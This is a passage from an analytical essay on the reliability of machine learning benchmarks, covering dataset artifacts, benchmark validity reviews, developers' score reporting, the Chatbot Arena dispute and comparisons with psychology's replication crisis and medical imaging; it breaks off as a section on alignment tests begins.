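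The 2021 paper's main examples were ImageNet and GLUE. ImageNet's builders took its categories from WordNet, a database of English words made for another purpose, and 45% of the pictures in one version came from the United States and about 1% from China. GLUE's builders gathered 30 proposals by informally surveying colleagues, then narrowed them down partly by practical criteria such as licensing and whether models still had room to improve. Bender's position had hardened within a year. She and Koller had recommended testing models on several tasks and had called efforts like SuperGLUE a good step, but the 2021 paper treats SuperGLUE as another false claim to generality.

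A finite test can support broad conclusions if its items are sampled at random from a known population. Pollsters, for example, can question a thousand people and draw conclusions about a whole country. Nobody has a list of the tasks that make up language understanding, so nobody can draw a random sample of them. This argument is the stronger part of Raji and colleagues' case, and it explains why they thought that enlarging or repairing general benchmarks would not help. They wanted benchmarks to cover specific, practical tasks, as the speech recognition tests of the 1980s had done. For broader questions, they recommended other methods, such as audits, error analysis, and removing parts of a system to see what each contributes.

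Most of the repairs to SNLI and VQA left unchallenged the core belief that raising benchmark scores is progress. Raji and colleagues directly challenged that belief for general benchmarks, but accepted that a higher score on a well-defined task can be an improvement at that task.

### When critics claim too little

Samuel Bowman, himself a benchmark builder, thought the correction had gone too far in places. In *The Dangers of Underclaiming* (2021), he argued that researchers were making false or misleading statements about what models could not do. Many cited failures of old models as if they applied to current ones.

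His main example was a 2017 experiment by Robin Jia and Percy Liang on SQuAD, a reading benchmark. They added misleading sentences to the passages, which fooled the models but not people. Papers published in 2020 still cited the result as evidence about "current deep learning systems", although models had changed a lot since 2017. The scores below measure how closely a model's answers match the correct ones.

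| Model | Year | Original SQuAD | With misleading sentences | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReasoNet | 2017 | 81 | 39 | 42 |
| BERT-Base | 2018 | 87 | 64 | 23 |
| XLNet-Base | 2019 | 89 | 69 | 20 |

The weakness was real, though the critics had exaggerated it. By 2019 the loss had halved, but a trick that hardly affected people still lowered the score of the newest model in the table by 20 points.

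Bowman also took a random sample of ten papers from the analysis track of a 2021 conference. None examined a model released after summer 2019, and five examined only BERT. The median delay between a model's release and the analysis was nearly three years. The sample was small, and a similar check of a later conference found a median of two years, but delays this long can mislead readers. On one test of commonsense reasoning in SuperGLUE, BERT did slightly worse than chance, while the newer DeBERTa scored 96%. Readers of the literature would find the successes of new models reported alongside the failures of old ones, and might think both described the same technology.

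Bender and Koller's argument concerns what a model could learn in principle from text alone, but some researchers misused it as evidence about how particular models behave. One paper cited it to justify a new training technique that still used only text, so by the original argument the technique could not have helped.

Bowman thought underclaiming was dangerous as well as inaccurate. A company that can see its system working has little reason to trust researchers who say it understands nothing, and may then ignore their accurate warnings about bias. Underclaiming also makes it harder to prepare for more capable models. He did not deny that hype was a serious problem, or that poor benchmarks had given researchers good reason to distrust high scores.

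He proposed that anyone who reports a failure should state what kind of model failed, whether it is much weaker than the current best, and whether the test's designers set out to trick it or a similar model. He proposed no matching rule for successes, because developers routinely recheck those on each new model, but few people recheck failures. His examples also show that sceptics of the benchmarks, too, can respond in the theory-preserving ways Chinn and Brewer described, as when they keep citing the 2017 result and ignore newer data.

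### What language researchers believed in 2022

In May and June 2022, a group that included Bowman surveyed natural language processing (NLP) researchers about disputed questions in their field. *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) reports the answers of 327 people who had each written at least two recent papers for the field's main conferences. The respondents also predicted how many of their colleagues would agree with each statement in the survey.

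| Statement | Agreed | Predicted agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Most published NLP research is of dubious scientific value | 67% | 48% |
| A model with only text to learn from could understand language in some non-trivial sense | 51% | 49% |
| Text-only benchmarks can, in principle, measure how well a model understands language | 36% | 47% |
| Scaling up existing methods could solve practically any important NLP problem | 17% | 47% |

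Most respondents also thought the field focused too much on improving benchmark scores, and they greatly overestimated how useful their colleagues found benchmarks. A community can continue a practice that most of its members doubt because each member assumes the others believe in it. For example, a young researcher who thinks leaderboards are overrated may still try to top one because they expect reviewers to demand it.

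The survey reached only about 5% of eligible researchers. Over half of respondents worked in the United States, and 37% had heard about the survey on Twitter, so people with strong opinions may have been more likely to take part. Michael and colleagues asked the questions only once, so the answers cannot show whether opinion had changed since the first artifact studies. They do show that by 2022 open doubt about benchmarks was no longer fringe among the people who used them.

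### What benchmark papers check

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) provides the most systematic evidence about practice. The review began with 46,114 papers published between 2018 and 2024 at six leading machine learning and language conferences, which a keyword search reduced to 2,189. A language model then screened out clearly irrelevant papers, and 29 experts read the remaining 522 and kept 445 that introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one. The experts recorded the ability each benchmark was meant to test, how its builders had chosen and scored the questions, and what the builders concluded from the results.

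| What the reviewers found | Share of the 445 benchmarks |
|---|---|
| A definition of the ability being tested | 78.2% |
| Some evidence of construct validity | 53.4% |
| A comparison with other benchmarks of similar abilities | 35.2% |
| A comparison with human performance | 32.4% |
| A comparison with a more realistic setting | 31.2% |
| At least some random sampling of questions | 17.1% |
| Estimates of uncertainty or statistical tests | 16.0% |

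The figures near the top of the table are less reassuring than they look. Almost half of the definitions concerned abilities whose meaning is disputed, such as "harmlessness", so only about 41% of all the benchmarks had a widely accepted definition. The reviewers also interpreted "evidence" generously, accepting even a statement that the design captured users' intentions better than earlier designs did.

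When scores are reported without statistics, readers can mistake chance differences for real ones. Suppose one model gets 80% of 500 questions right and another gets 82%. If the two scores are independent, the standard error of the difference is about 2.5 points, so a two-point lead could easily be chance. Comparing the models question by question can give a more precise answer, but readers can't do that from the two percentages alone.

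Choosing questions for convenience can also limit what a score means. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, a mathematics competition that does not allow calculators. Its problems therefore use numbers that keep the arithmetic manageable, so a good score does not predict how well a model will handle larger numbers. Of the 445 benchmarks, 12.3% took all their questions from easily available sources.

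Their review has its own limits. Agreement between two reviewers reading the same paper was only moderate, averaging 0.52 on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. They also pooled all the years. Because most of the papers were recent, the shares show how far practice still fell short by 2024, but not whether it improved after 2018.

Bean and colleagues turned their findings into an eight-part checklist that covers defining the ability, excluding unrelated skills, sampling questions, reusing old data, leakage, statistics, analysing errors and justifying the test's validity. They tried it on GSM8k, a benchmark of school arithmetic problems. Its builders had defined the task well and reported results over several runs, but they had not set questions aside to check for leakage or analysed the models' mistakes. Bean and colleagues concluded that GSM8k is generally a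 valid test of school mathematics, but that people should be more careful about interpreting it as a test of logical reasoning.

There is also a statistical way to check whether several benchmarks measure the same ability. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) borrows it from the social sciences. If a group of benchmarks all measure mathematical reasoning, models' scores on them should rise and fall together, and should be less closely related to scores on tests of other abilities. In its simplest form, the method treats each score as

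xᵢⱼ = λⱼθᵢ + εᵢⱼ,

where xᵢⱼ is model *i*'s score on benchmark *j*, measured from the benchmark's average, θᵢ is the model's ability, λⱼ is how strongly the benchmark reflects that ability, and εᵢⱼ is everything else. This gives a partial answer to Raji and colleagues, since it treats general ability as something to test for instead of assuming that one benchmark represents it. But the shared factor need not be the intended ability. If one developer trained on the leaked questions of every mathematics benchmark, its scores would rise together too.

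### What companies say the scores measure

Bean and colleagues examined only conference papers. In *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*, Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026) examined the release announcements for 139 models from 11 leading developers in 2025 and found 231 different benchmarks. Of these, 63.2% appeared in only one developer's announcements, and 38.5% appeared for only one model. Even the most popular, AIME 2025, appeared in fewer than half of the announcements, so a buyer often could not compare two models on the same test.

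Developers also changed their descriptions of what a benchmark measured. Its builders describe LiveCodeBench as a test of coding, but only 53.7% of the announcements that used it presented it that way. Some developers listed it under reasoning or the ability to act as an agent. xAI first called it a test of coding and later placed it under "Cost-efficient Intelligence". Some of this relabeling is defensible because programming does require reasoning, but a claim about reasoning needs more evidence than a claim about programming, and developers used the same benchmark score to support both.

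The most popular benchmarks of general knowledge and reasoning had similar problems. About three-quarters of the announcements cited at least one of the top five. The builders of all five distinguished knowledge from reasoning without defining the difference. Two of them, MMMU and MMLU-Pro, were explicitly meant to help track progress towards artificial general intelligence. GPQA's builders instead wanted difficult questions for experiments on how people can supervise models whose answers they cannot easily check, yet companies cite its scores as evidence of what a model knows.

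Some benchmark builders limited their claims. "Humanity's Last Exam", which introduced a collection of very difficult academic questions under the same name, warned that a high score would not by itself indicate general intelligence or an ability to do independent research. But the name suggests a larger claim, and the original plan was to call the benchmark "Humanity's Last Stand".

Criticism of that benchmark seems to have had little effect on its use. In July 2025 the research organisation FutureHouse reported that published research contradicted the official answers to about 29% of its text-only chemistry and biology questions. More than 60% of the year's announcements that mentioned the benchmark came after that report. Chemistry, biology and medicine make up about 18% of the questions, so if the same error rate held across those subjects, roughly 5% of the benchmark's answers would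 be wrong. A developer might reasonably find that tolerable for comparing models, but it matters more once the best models score so high that they differ by only a few points.

Baack and colleagues conclude that benchmarks in these announcements serve more to tell a story of progress than to provide standard measurements. Their data cover a single year, so they cannot show that companies used to be more careful. The study also leaves out system cards, where developers report safety tests and sometimes leakage checks, though the announcements are still the better guide to what companies want the public to believe.

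Companies also choose how to run a test, such as how to word the instructions and which tools to give the model. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* describes how these choices make scores difficult to compare. Developers rarely disclose these choices, according to The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway*, which summarises Epoch AI's analysis.

### Rules for datasets and papers

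Researchers had begun writing disclosure rules well before these reviews. In *Datasheets for Datasets*, Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed that every dataset come with answers to standard questions about why its makers built it, how they collected the data and what people should use it for. A datasheet for SNLI could have recorded the workers' instructions, but it would not have revealed the artifacts those instructions helped cause. In 2021, Raji and colleagues still described dataset documentation as often underdeveloped.

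NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, introduced a reproducibility checklist in 2019 along with a policy that encouraged authors to share code. Its organisers reported that the share of accepted papers with code rose from about half to about three-quarters. Because the checklist and the policy arrived together, nobody can say how much the checklist contributed. A later version asks about error bars, but authors may answer no. The 16% rate of statistical testing in Bean and colleagues' review suggests that questions of this kind had not made such tests routine in benchmark papers, although the review doesn't measure compliance directly because it covers six conferences and some earlier years.

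In 2021 NeurIPS also opened a separate track for papers on datasets and benchmarks. It gave researchers more credit for building them, which the field had tended to undervalue. Raji and colleagues published their critique there that year, and Bean and colleagues published theirs in 2025. The track gives critics a respected place to publish, but it also rewards researchers for producing more benchmarks.

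Rules for withdrawing datasets developed mostly in response to a problem other than misleading benchmarks. In 2020 the Massachusetts Institute of Technology withdrew Tiny Images, a collection of 80 million small pictures, after researchers found racist and sexist slurs among its labels. CIFAR-10, whose images came from that collection, stayed in use. Benchmarks that mislead people about a model's ability have usually caused less outrage, and a company can keep reporting scores on one after others have stopped, as Anthropic did with SWE-bench Verified.

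The strictest list of requirements, REFORMS, is for scientists in other fields who use machine learning. Nineteen researchers, including Kapoor, Narayanan and Raji, published its 32 questions in 2024. Authors have to state what population their claims cover, how they kept training and test data apart, and how uncertain their results are. Such questions might have helped the political scientists whose civil war predictions were affected by data leakage, because researchers who have to describe how they filled in missing values may notice that they used the test data to do it. But the answers depend on how well authors know their own data, and a reviewer who cannot run the code has to trust them.

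*Benchmarks as Microscopes* (2024) argues that most efforts at rigour react to flawed work after it appears instead of establishing good practice beforehand, and calls for a separate discipline of model measurement. The history of these reporting rules largely fits that criticism. The rules also do little to change the field's central beliefs, because a researcher can answer every question on every checklist and still treat first place on a leaderboard as proof of progress.

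### The dispute over Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena, which started as an academic project in 2023, avoids fixed questions altogether. A visitor types a request, sees answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The operators turn the votes into a score for each model, using a method that allows for the strength of its opponents. On the usual scale, the chance that model A beats model B is

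P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400)),

where R_A and R_B are their scores. Visitors constantly supply new requests, so no developer can memorise the test in advance. The leaderboard became one of the most influential in the industry.

In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) used records of about two million votes and found that a few companies had privately tested many versions of a model and published only the best result, which could give them an advantage. Meta tested 27 versions before it released Llama 4.

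Selection of this kind inflates a score even when the versions are equally good. If 27 identical versions are each measured with a standard error of 10 points, luck alone will make the highest score about 20 points too high on average. A model with a 20-point lead should win about 53% of its contests, so the error is small but enough to reorder closely matched models. Real versions differ in quality, so part of the gain from choosing the best one is genuine. New votes after the release can correct this error, provided the operators keep them separate from the earlier ones.

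Singh and colleagues also found large differences in access to data. Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all votes and requests, while 83 open-weight models, which anyone can download, had received 29.7% between them. In a controlled experiment, increasing the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70% raised its win rate on a related test from 23.5% to 49.9%. The operators had also stopped showing 205 of 243 public models without announcing it, and their official list of retired models had only 47 names. The scoring method cannot reliably compare models that never face the same opponents under similar conditions.

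Most of the researchers worked for Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard. They disclosed this, and said they had started the study because one of their models seemed to appear less often than its rivals. Their interest is a reason to check the analysis carefully, but it does not change how many versions Meta tested.

The operators rejected the charge of unfairness, replying that every developer was free to submit more models and that it made no sense to publish scores for unreleased models the public could not try. The first reply does not address the statistical problem, because picking the best of several scores inflates the result even if every developer can do it. The second is a stronger objection to Singh and colleagues' demand that the operators permanently publish every private result. Publishing only the number of versions a company had tested would answer much of that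 objection and still let readers judge how much luck might have raised the score.

The leaderboard's operators did change some practices. In December 2024, after Cohere's first enquiries, they published a policy that promised consistent sampling of models, though Singh and colleagues observed further differences in sampling afterwards. When it emerged in April 2025 that the version of Llama 4 on the leaderboard was not the one Meta had released publicly, the operators added the public version and said they would tighten their rules. After the study appeared, they also said they would revise how they chose which models to show. These were repairs to the leaderboard's procedures. Both sides wanted to preserve the leaderboard, and Singh and colleagues wrote that their recommendations would restore trust in it.

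### An audit trail for every score

Ganhotra's 2026 proposal would require every leaderboard to include an audit trail of leakage checks and second scores on cleaner questions. A datasheet describes a dataset at release, but an audit trail would also cover later problems, such as wrong answers being discovered or the questions ending up in training data. For Chatbot Arena, it could include the number of private model versions each developer had tried.

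Leaderboard operators could enforce this by refusing entries without a record, but nobody has the same control over a company's own announcement. A developer that also published a second, lower score would look worse than a rival that published only its higher score, so each has a reason to wait for the others to do it first. An agreement among the largest developers, or a demand from large customers, could remove that disadvantage.

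The proposal is a peripheral change because it keeps the leaderboard and adds information to it, but it could still threaten the core belief. If the second scores often changed the order of the models, readers would have less reason to think that the top-ranked model was the best, whereas a mostly unchanged order would support Hardt's defence of rankings. Raji and colleagues' recommendation would change more from the start, because a developer who followed it would report which specific tasks a model could do and where it failed, and would have no overall score to headline.

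## Why the evidence did not become a crisis

By 2026, researchers had found serious faults in many of the best-known benchmarks, yet they still compared models by benchmark score and treated first place as progress. Kuhn thought that persistent anomalies could push a field into crisis, but these faults did not cause one in machine learning. There are at least four explanations, but most were developed to answer related questions, such as how deep learning came to dominate AI. Those have to be extended to hollow scores before anyone can test them.

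### One measure in place of many

In *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture*, Koch and Peterson (2024) trace the change to how AI researchers judge one another's work. The two sociologists interviewed 45 people, including DARPA programme managers, early machine learning researchers and scientists at large technology companies. They also counted papers on five approaches to AI among 90,000 published between 1993 and 2018 at 14 leading venues.

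Koch and Peterson distinguish organic from formal evaluation. In organic evaluation, scientists accept or forget a result over several years, weighing its accuracy, simplicity, cost, explanatory power and much else. Nobody runs the process or settles it with a single measure. In formal evaluation, a central body chooses one or a few values and a standard way to measure them, as in a clinical trial. This gives a quick answer that outsiders can understand. Most sciences use both, but Koch and Peterson argue that AI came to rely almost entirely on formal evaluation.

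Organic evaluation had worked badly in AI. The field's founders could not agree on what intelligence was, and their computers were too weak to test most of their theories. DARPA gave a few elite groups millions of dollars with few conditions. Its programme managers often lacked the expertise to assess the work, so they judged it by how confidently researchers spoke and how others in the room reacted. The market for expert systems, which were programs built from hand-written rules, collapsed in the late 1980s, and much of the funding disappeared.

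DARPA's speech recognition competitions replaced this with a single measure, accuracy on unseen recordings. In the first competition, in 1987, a statistical model narrowly beat a rule-based system from Carnegie Mellon University. A year later, with five more teams competing, the statistical approach won decisively. Linguists had dismissed such models as "dumb engineering", and years of argument had not settled the dispute.

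For a while, researchers still valued more than final accuracy. Many early papers included a learning curve, a graph of accuracy against the number of training examples, which showed readers which method needed the least data. Tables of final accuracy have since largely replaced these graphs. In 2012 AlexNet won the ImageNet competition with a design much like one from 1989, but with 60 million adjustable numbers instead of about 10,000. From 2013 the number of deep learning papers rose sharply, while the number on other approaches stayed roughly flat even though the field was growing fast. Koch and Peterson call the result a monoculture. A scientist at Apple told them that adding data and computing power at least guarantees some improvement, whereas nobody can predict an intellectual breakthrough.

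Their account implies that a critic who shows a score to be hollow has no other accepted standard for calling the work a failure. The critic can only propose a better benchmark, as most critics of SNLI did. Ali Rahimi and Ben Recht appealed to rigour instead at NeurIPS in 2017. Accepting a prize for older work, they compared deep learning to alchemy because researchers trained networks by trial and error without understanding them. Yann LeCun replied by appealing to performance. He said that rejecting methods that work better because nobody can yet explain them is like searching for lost keys under a street light. *The Social Structure of Scientific Evaluation*, a later version of Koch and Peterson's paper, adds that large networks are so opaque that colleagues find it hard to judge them by anything other than performance.

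In AIhub's *The life of a dataset in machine learning research* (2022), Koch describes an earlier study, conducted with three colleagues, of about 130 research communities, each working on one task. These communities had been concentrating on fewer datasets since 2015. Datasets from about 12 of some 400 institutions accounted for at least half of all usage, and many communities preferred datasets built for other tasks. Koch suggests that researchers may need a widely recognised dataset for their papers to seem legitimate, even when they know of a more suitable one. That would make a flawed benchmark hard to abandon, though the study measured only usage and Koch says it cannot show that any harm occurred.

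If borrowing datasets and concentrating on a few of them protects flawed benchmarks, language researchers are likely to abandon theirs sooner, because they build more of their own datasets and borrow less. GLUE lasted only about a year as a serious test, while ImageNet lasted nearly ten years. But this comparison is only weak support for the explanation, because models also improved much faster on GLUE.

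Koch and Peterson's history ends in 2021, and later events fit their explanation less well. Baack and colleagues examined 11 developers' announcements from 2025 and found that, for most benchmarks, only one developer reported results. If a shared measure had been preventing argument over what counts as progress, that argument should have reopened once developers stopped sharing one. Instead, companies mostly chose the numbers they wanted to report. Critics also had standards other than benchmark scores, since by 2022 two-thirds of surveyed language researchers thought most published work in their field was of dubious scientific value. The explanation therefore accounts better for researchers' careers than for their beliefs, because they could doubt the scores but still depended on them for publication.

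### Numbers as an answer to distrust

In Campolo's account, AI was usually in conflict, unlike the settled field that Kuhn's "normal science" suggests. Researchers held rival theories of intelligence, and enthusiasts clashed with people who called the work alchemy. Campolo therefore calls benchmarking "normalizing research", a continuing effort to calm these conflicts so that work can go on. Researchers who disagree about the nature of language can still agree on which program made fewer errors.

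Theodore Porter's history *Trust in Numbers* (1995) describes how the US Army Corps of Engineers came to use cost-benefit analysis. The engineers, who had no natural preference for the method, adopted it when politicians and rival agencies challenged their judgement, because a standard calculation was easier to defend than an expert's opinion. Speech recognition researchers similarly accepted automatic scoring after John Pierce's attack on their field had left them with little credibility or money.

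Campolo's other hypothesis, "extrapolation", is that researchers expect each state-of-the-art model to give way to a slightly better one. When a benchmark nears its maximum score, they build another with more "headroom", and the series continues without a break. SWE-bench and its successors fit this well, since evidence against one benchmark became a reason to build the next.

Campolo's account also suggests why evidence against benchmarks was unlikely to cause the kind of crisis Kuhn described. Machine learning had already lost credibility once, and the field had adopted benchmarks to restore it. Someone who remembered when funders relied on confident talk could accept that SNLI was badly flawed and still prefer a flawed test to none.

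If researchers adopt numbers because their field is weak and distrusted, they should rely on numbers less once it has money and prestige. AI companies had plenty of both by the 2020s, yet they published more scores than ever. The explanation may still hold if the scores were now meant for a different audience. In his essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, Hardt notes that chief executives now recite scores on MMLU, a set of 14,042 multiple-choice questions, to shareholders. Shareholders are probably no better able to judge a model directly than DARPA's managers were.

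The other difficulty is that benchmarks did not end the theoretical disputes. In the 2022 survey, language researchers split almost evenly on whether a model trained only on text could understand language in some non-trivial sense. That result is compatible with a weaker claim, that benchmarks let researchers on both sides keep working without settling the question. Campolo offers both ideas as hypotheses in a short commentary, without new data to test them.

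### Customs that limited the damage

Hardt's explanation is that benchmarks did less harm than the textbooks predicted, partly because of how researchers used them. One relevant custom is that researchers usually publish a model only if it clearly beats the previous best. Avrim Blum and Hardt turned this custom into an algorithm called the Ladder. When someone submits a model with score *s*, and the best score so far is *b*, the leaderboard announces

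*s* if *s* > *b* + η, and otherwise *b* again,

where η is a small margin. Blum and Hardt proved that a leaderboard run this way keeps an accurate estimate of the best model's performance, even when people choose new submissions in response to earlier scores.

For example, when a team submits the 200 random-guessing models to an ordinary leaderboard for the invented benchmark, it gets back 200 slightly different scores and uses the differences to work out some of the answers. If the best score is already 80%, the Ladder returns 80% for every submission, and the team learns almost nothing. A real research community leaks more information than the Ladder does, because when the test set is public, a team can see the scores of its own failed attempts. The publishing custom limits only what other teams learn from those attempts.

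If such customs protected the field, fresh tests should show little damage where researchers followed them and more where they did not. The evidence largely fits this prediction. Image classifiers trained on the same pictures ranked in much the same order on new ones. Language models were trained on different and mostly secret data, and some lost about 8 points on fresh arithmetic problems while others lost none. Meta privately tested 27 versions of a model on Chatbot Arena before a release, the kind of selection the publishing custom is supposed to restrain.

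But the customs address only one kind of fault. No rule about when to publish could have removed "sleeping" as a cue to contradiction in SNLI. Even a ranking obtained by good practice can mislead about which method will do better later. *There Are Futures That Benchmark-Driven AI Cannot See* (Lotfi, Iranmanesh and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of the support vector machine, a simpler kind of model. It looked stronger than neural networks on the benchmarks of the late 1990s, and many researchers switched to it. Neural networks overtook it only after computers, datasets and training methods had improved.

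Hardt writes that the field escaped "mostly by sheer luck" and that benchmarks now face a crisis because the conditions of the ImageNet years no longer hold. Most researchers and companies have not acted as if there were a crisis. The field's customs may explain why the early damage was small, but not why people stayed calm after those customs had weakened.

### The argument from continued progress

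The simplest explanation is that researchers carried on because the programme was working. Hardt argues that if progress in AI is real, then benchmarks must, in some sense, have worked. Lakatos would have judged the programme by whether it kept producing new results or only excuses for old ones, and machine learning has produced many new results.

Protein structure prediction is a strong example. Since 1994, a competition called CASP has asked entrants to predict the shapes of proteins that laboratories have worked out but not yet published, so entrants cannot have memorised the answers. Google DeepMind entered its program AlphaFold twice, and according to Koch and Peterson, the second entry effectively solved the task. Freiesleben and Zezulka describe the 2024 Nobel Prize for this work as the first for research driven by benchmarks.

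One case from mathematics had no answer key. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He had found it with the company's model Claude, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). The proof is written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The next day, after several independent checks, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). A leaked test cannot explain this result, because nobody had a proof to leak, and a superficial cue could not have produced it, because the checker accepts only valid steps.

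These successes refute the view that AI's progress was an illusion created by bad tests, but they don't show that any particular score was sound. For example, a proof about prime numbers doesn't help us work out how much memorisation contributed to Claude Opus 4.7's 64.3% on SWE-bench Pro. CASP and Lean also have unusually good graders, because a laboratory can measure a protein's shape and a proof either passes the checker or fails. Models could much more easily match SNLI's labels or pass SWE-bench's hidden tests for the wrong reason.

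Lotfi and colleagues accept the successes but question how much credit benchmarks deserve. Neural networks won out on benchmarks in 2012, but a few researchers had kept working on them through long periods when other methods did better. In translation, researchers had tried neural methods by 1997, but older statistical methods dominated until faster computers and better training made the neural ones competitive. The graphics chips that made AlexNet practical came from video games. On this view, benchmark success depended on ideas from other kinds of research, and nobody can count the ideas that were abandoned because they scored badly. Lotfi and colleagues concede that they cannot name one that was lost for good, so the size of the loss cannot be tested. Their objection weakens the claim that benchmarks caused the progress, but researchers still saw progress and had reason to continue.

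A more serious problem is that nobody in 2018 could have dismissed the evidence against SNLI because of a proof that appeared in 2026. Researchers at the time had to rely on progress they could already see, such as falling error rates in speech and image recognition. Later results can show that their confidence was justified, but they did not cause it.

In one case, people did not blame benchmarking even though it had not led to progress. In 2017 social scientists organised the Fragile Families Challenge, a competition to predict events in young people's lives. All the models did poorly. Koch and Peterson attribute the failure to sparse data, and Freiesleben and Zezulka report that some researchers wondered whether life events are simply unpredictable. If trust in benchmarks depended only on progress, this failure should have reduced it. But the case is weak evidence, because it was one competition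 in a field that had only borrowed the method.

### What the explanations predict elsewhere

All four explanations fit much of what happened in machine learning, so a better test is to apply them to fields with different circumstances. Psychology had no leaderboards but faced similar evidence that published results were unreliable. Medical imaging used the same neural networks as the rest of machine learning, but hospitals could check the models on their own patients. The predictions below extend the four explanations to these fields.

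| Explanation | Prediction for psychology | Prediction for chest X-ray models |
|---|---|---|
| One measure replaced many | Critics can appeal to other standards, so reform comes early | Hollow scores destroy confidence in a model, because hospitals have their own standard |
| Numbers answer distrust | Outside pressure leads to impersonal rules | Doubt leads to another formal test, not a return to expert opinion |
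| Customs limited the damage | Without shared test sets, many results fail when others repeat them | Good customs do not help if the shortcut is in both the training and test images |
| The programme kept working | Failed replications cause a crisis, because few results have proved themselves outside the laboratory | Researchers reject the failed models but keep the method |

### Psychology's reform movement

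Machine learning researchers have often pointed to psychology as a warning. *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship* (2018) observed that poor experimental standards had damaged trust in psychology, and recalled Drew McDermott's similar warning to AI researchers in 1976 that "if we can't criticize ourselves, someone else will save us the trouble".

Hullman, Kapoor and colleagues (2022), in *The worst of both worlds*, compare how research goes wrong in social psychology and machine learning. Social psychologists typically tested whether some small influence changes behaviour, for example whether thinking about old age makes people act older. They often looked for small effects in few people, using imprecise measurements. After seeing the data, they could also choose which participants to exclude or which outcome to report, then publish whatever was statistically significant. Machine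 learning researchers have similar freedom when they filter data and adjust a model's settings. Researchers in both fields put too much faith in a standard procedure, which is random assignment in psychology and the split between training and test data in machine learning.

Psychologists had been writing about basic problems with their methods since the 1960s, but large-scale reform began only in the 2010s. In 2015 the Open Science Collaboration, a group of several hundred researchers, reported repeating 100 published studies. Of the original studies, 97% had found a statistically significant effect, compared with only 36% of the repetitions. In *Many Labs*, a series of joint projects, laboratories around the world tested the same well-known effects. Psychologists began registering their study plans before collecting data, and some journals agreed to accept papers before anyone knew the results.

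The delay counts against the idea that a field with many standards corrects itself sooner. Psychology had peer review, competing theories and no dominant metric, yet its critics waited more than 40 years. Porter's mechanism fits the case better, though imperfectly. Psychologists responded to distrust with impersonal rules, as he would predict, but much of the pressure came from other psychologists rather than from outside.

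Hardt's explanation fits the evidence. Most psychology results failed to reach significance when the studies were repeated, while the ranking of image classifiers mostly stayed the same on a new test. The psychology studies tested whether an effect exists, and the classifier comparison tested which model is better. That difference also helps explain why lower scores did little harm in machine learning. When an effect fails to appear again, a psychologist may have nothing left of the original finding, but an ImageNet model that drops from 83% to 72% still recognises most pictures.

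The argument from continued progress also fits psychology, if what matters is the progress people believe they see. For decades, journals full of positive findings gave psychologists the impression that their methods worked, and failed replications then destroyed much of that impression. Evidence of hollow scores could not have the same effect in machine learning, because people could also see translation programs and speech recognisers improving in everyday use.

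The comparison suggests a further cause, not included in the four explanations, which is that separate teams repeated the work instead of doing it jointly. *Perspectives on Machine Learning from Psychology's Reproducibility Crisis* (2021) contrasts psychology's joint replications with the competition that is normal in machine learning, and recommends a movement like *Many Labs* to repeat important findings without using the original code. Individual teams rebuilt ImageNet and wrote new arithmetic problems, but each reported on a different benchmark. Nobody repeated 100 prominent machine learning results at once and announced how many had held up. That count might have been much harder to treat as a problem with one dataset.

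### Chest X-rays from other hospitals

In 2018 John Zech and colleagues trained neural networks to detect pneumonia on chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health and Mount Sinai Hospital in New York. On new images from the same institutions, the networks ranked an image with pneumonia above one without it about 93% of the time (an AUC of 0.931). On images from Indiana University, the AUC fell to 0.815.

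Pneumonia was present in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images but only 1.2% of those from NIH. A network could therefore improve its score by recognising the hospital, and Zech and colleagues showed that a network could do this for more than 99.9% of the images. A rule that ignored the lungs and rated every Mount Sinai image as riskier than every NIH image had an AUC of 0.861. The arithmetic is simple. About 92% of the pneumonia images came from Mount Sinai and about 80% of the others from NIH. Counting a pair from the same hospital as a coin toss gives

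0.92 × 0.80 + ½ (0.92 × 0.20 + 0.08 × 0.80) ≈ 0.86.

Some of the drop in Indiana may reflect real differences between patients, and in some comparisons scores did not fall significantly. The experiment still shows that recognising the hospital could account for much of the original score.

In 2021, Alex DeGrave, Joseph Janizek and Su-In Lee found the same fault in networks meant to detect COVID-19. The training images of patients with the disease came from different sources than those of patients without it. The networks did very well on held-out images from those sources and much worse on images from new hospitals. DeGrave and colleagues traced some of the networks' decisions to text markers at the edges of the images and to the position of patients' shoulders. The same year, Michael Roberts and colleagues reviewed 62 papers on diagnosing COVID-19 or predicting its course from medical scans,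 and judged that none of the models was fit for clinical use.

This result fits the prediction from Koch and Peterson's account. Hospitals can judge a model by whether it works on their patients, regardless of the leaderboard, and once researchers applied that standard, high scores did little to protect the models. The result also fits the other three predictions. Researchers asked for tests at more hospitals instead of returning to expert opinion, which agrees with Porter. Cleanly separating training and test images had not helped because both contained the shortcut, which shows the limit of the customs Hardt describes. Medical researchers also kept using neural networks, as one would expect of people who had seen the method succeed elsewhere.

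The two comparisons suggest that machine learning as a whole avoided a crisis mainly because it kept making progress. But they also show that progress across the field does little to support a particular claim. Neural networks were transforming speech recognition and translation in the same years that a pneumonia detector could raise its score by recognising the hospital. Without images from Indiana, its developers could have pointed to those successes and to an AUC of 0.931, but a doctor could not have judged from either whether to use the detector.

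## Alignment tests that turned out to measure something else

A model is aligned if it behaves as its developers intend, which includes being honest and respecting the limits people set. Much of the evidence about whether a model is aligned comes from benchmarks and staged tests, so it can be hollow for the same reasons as a reading or programming score. It can also make a model look more dangerous than it is.

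### Truthfulness without the question

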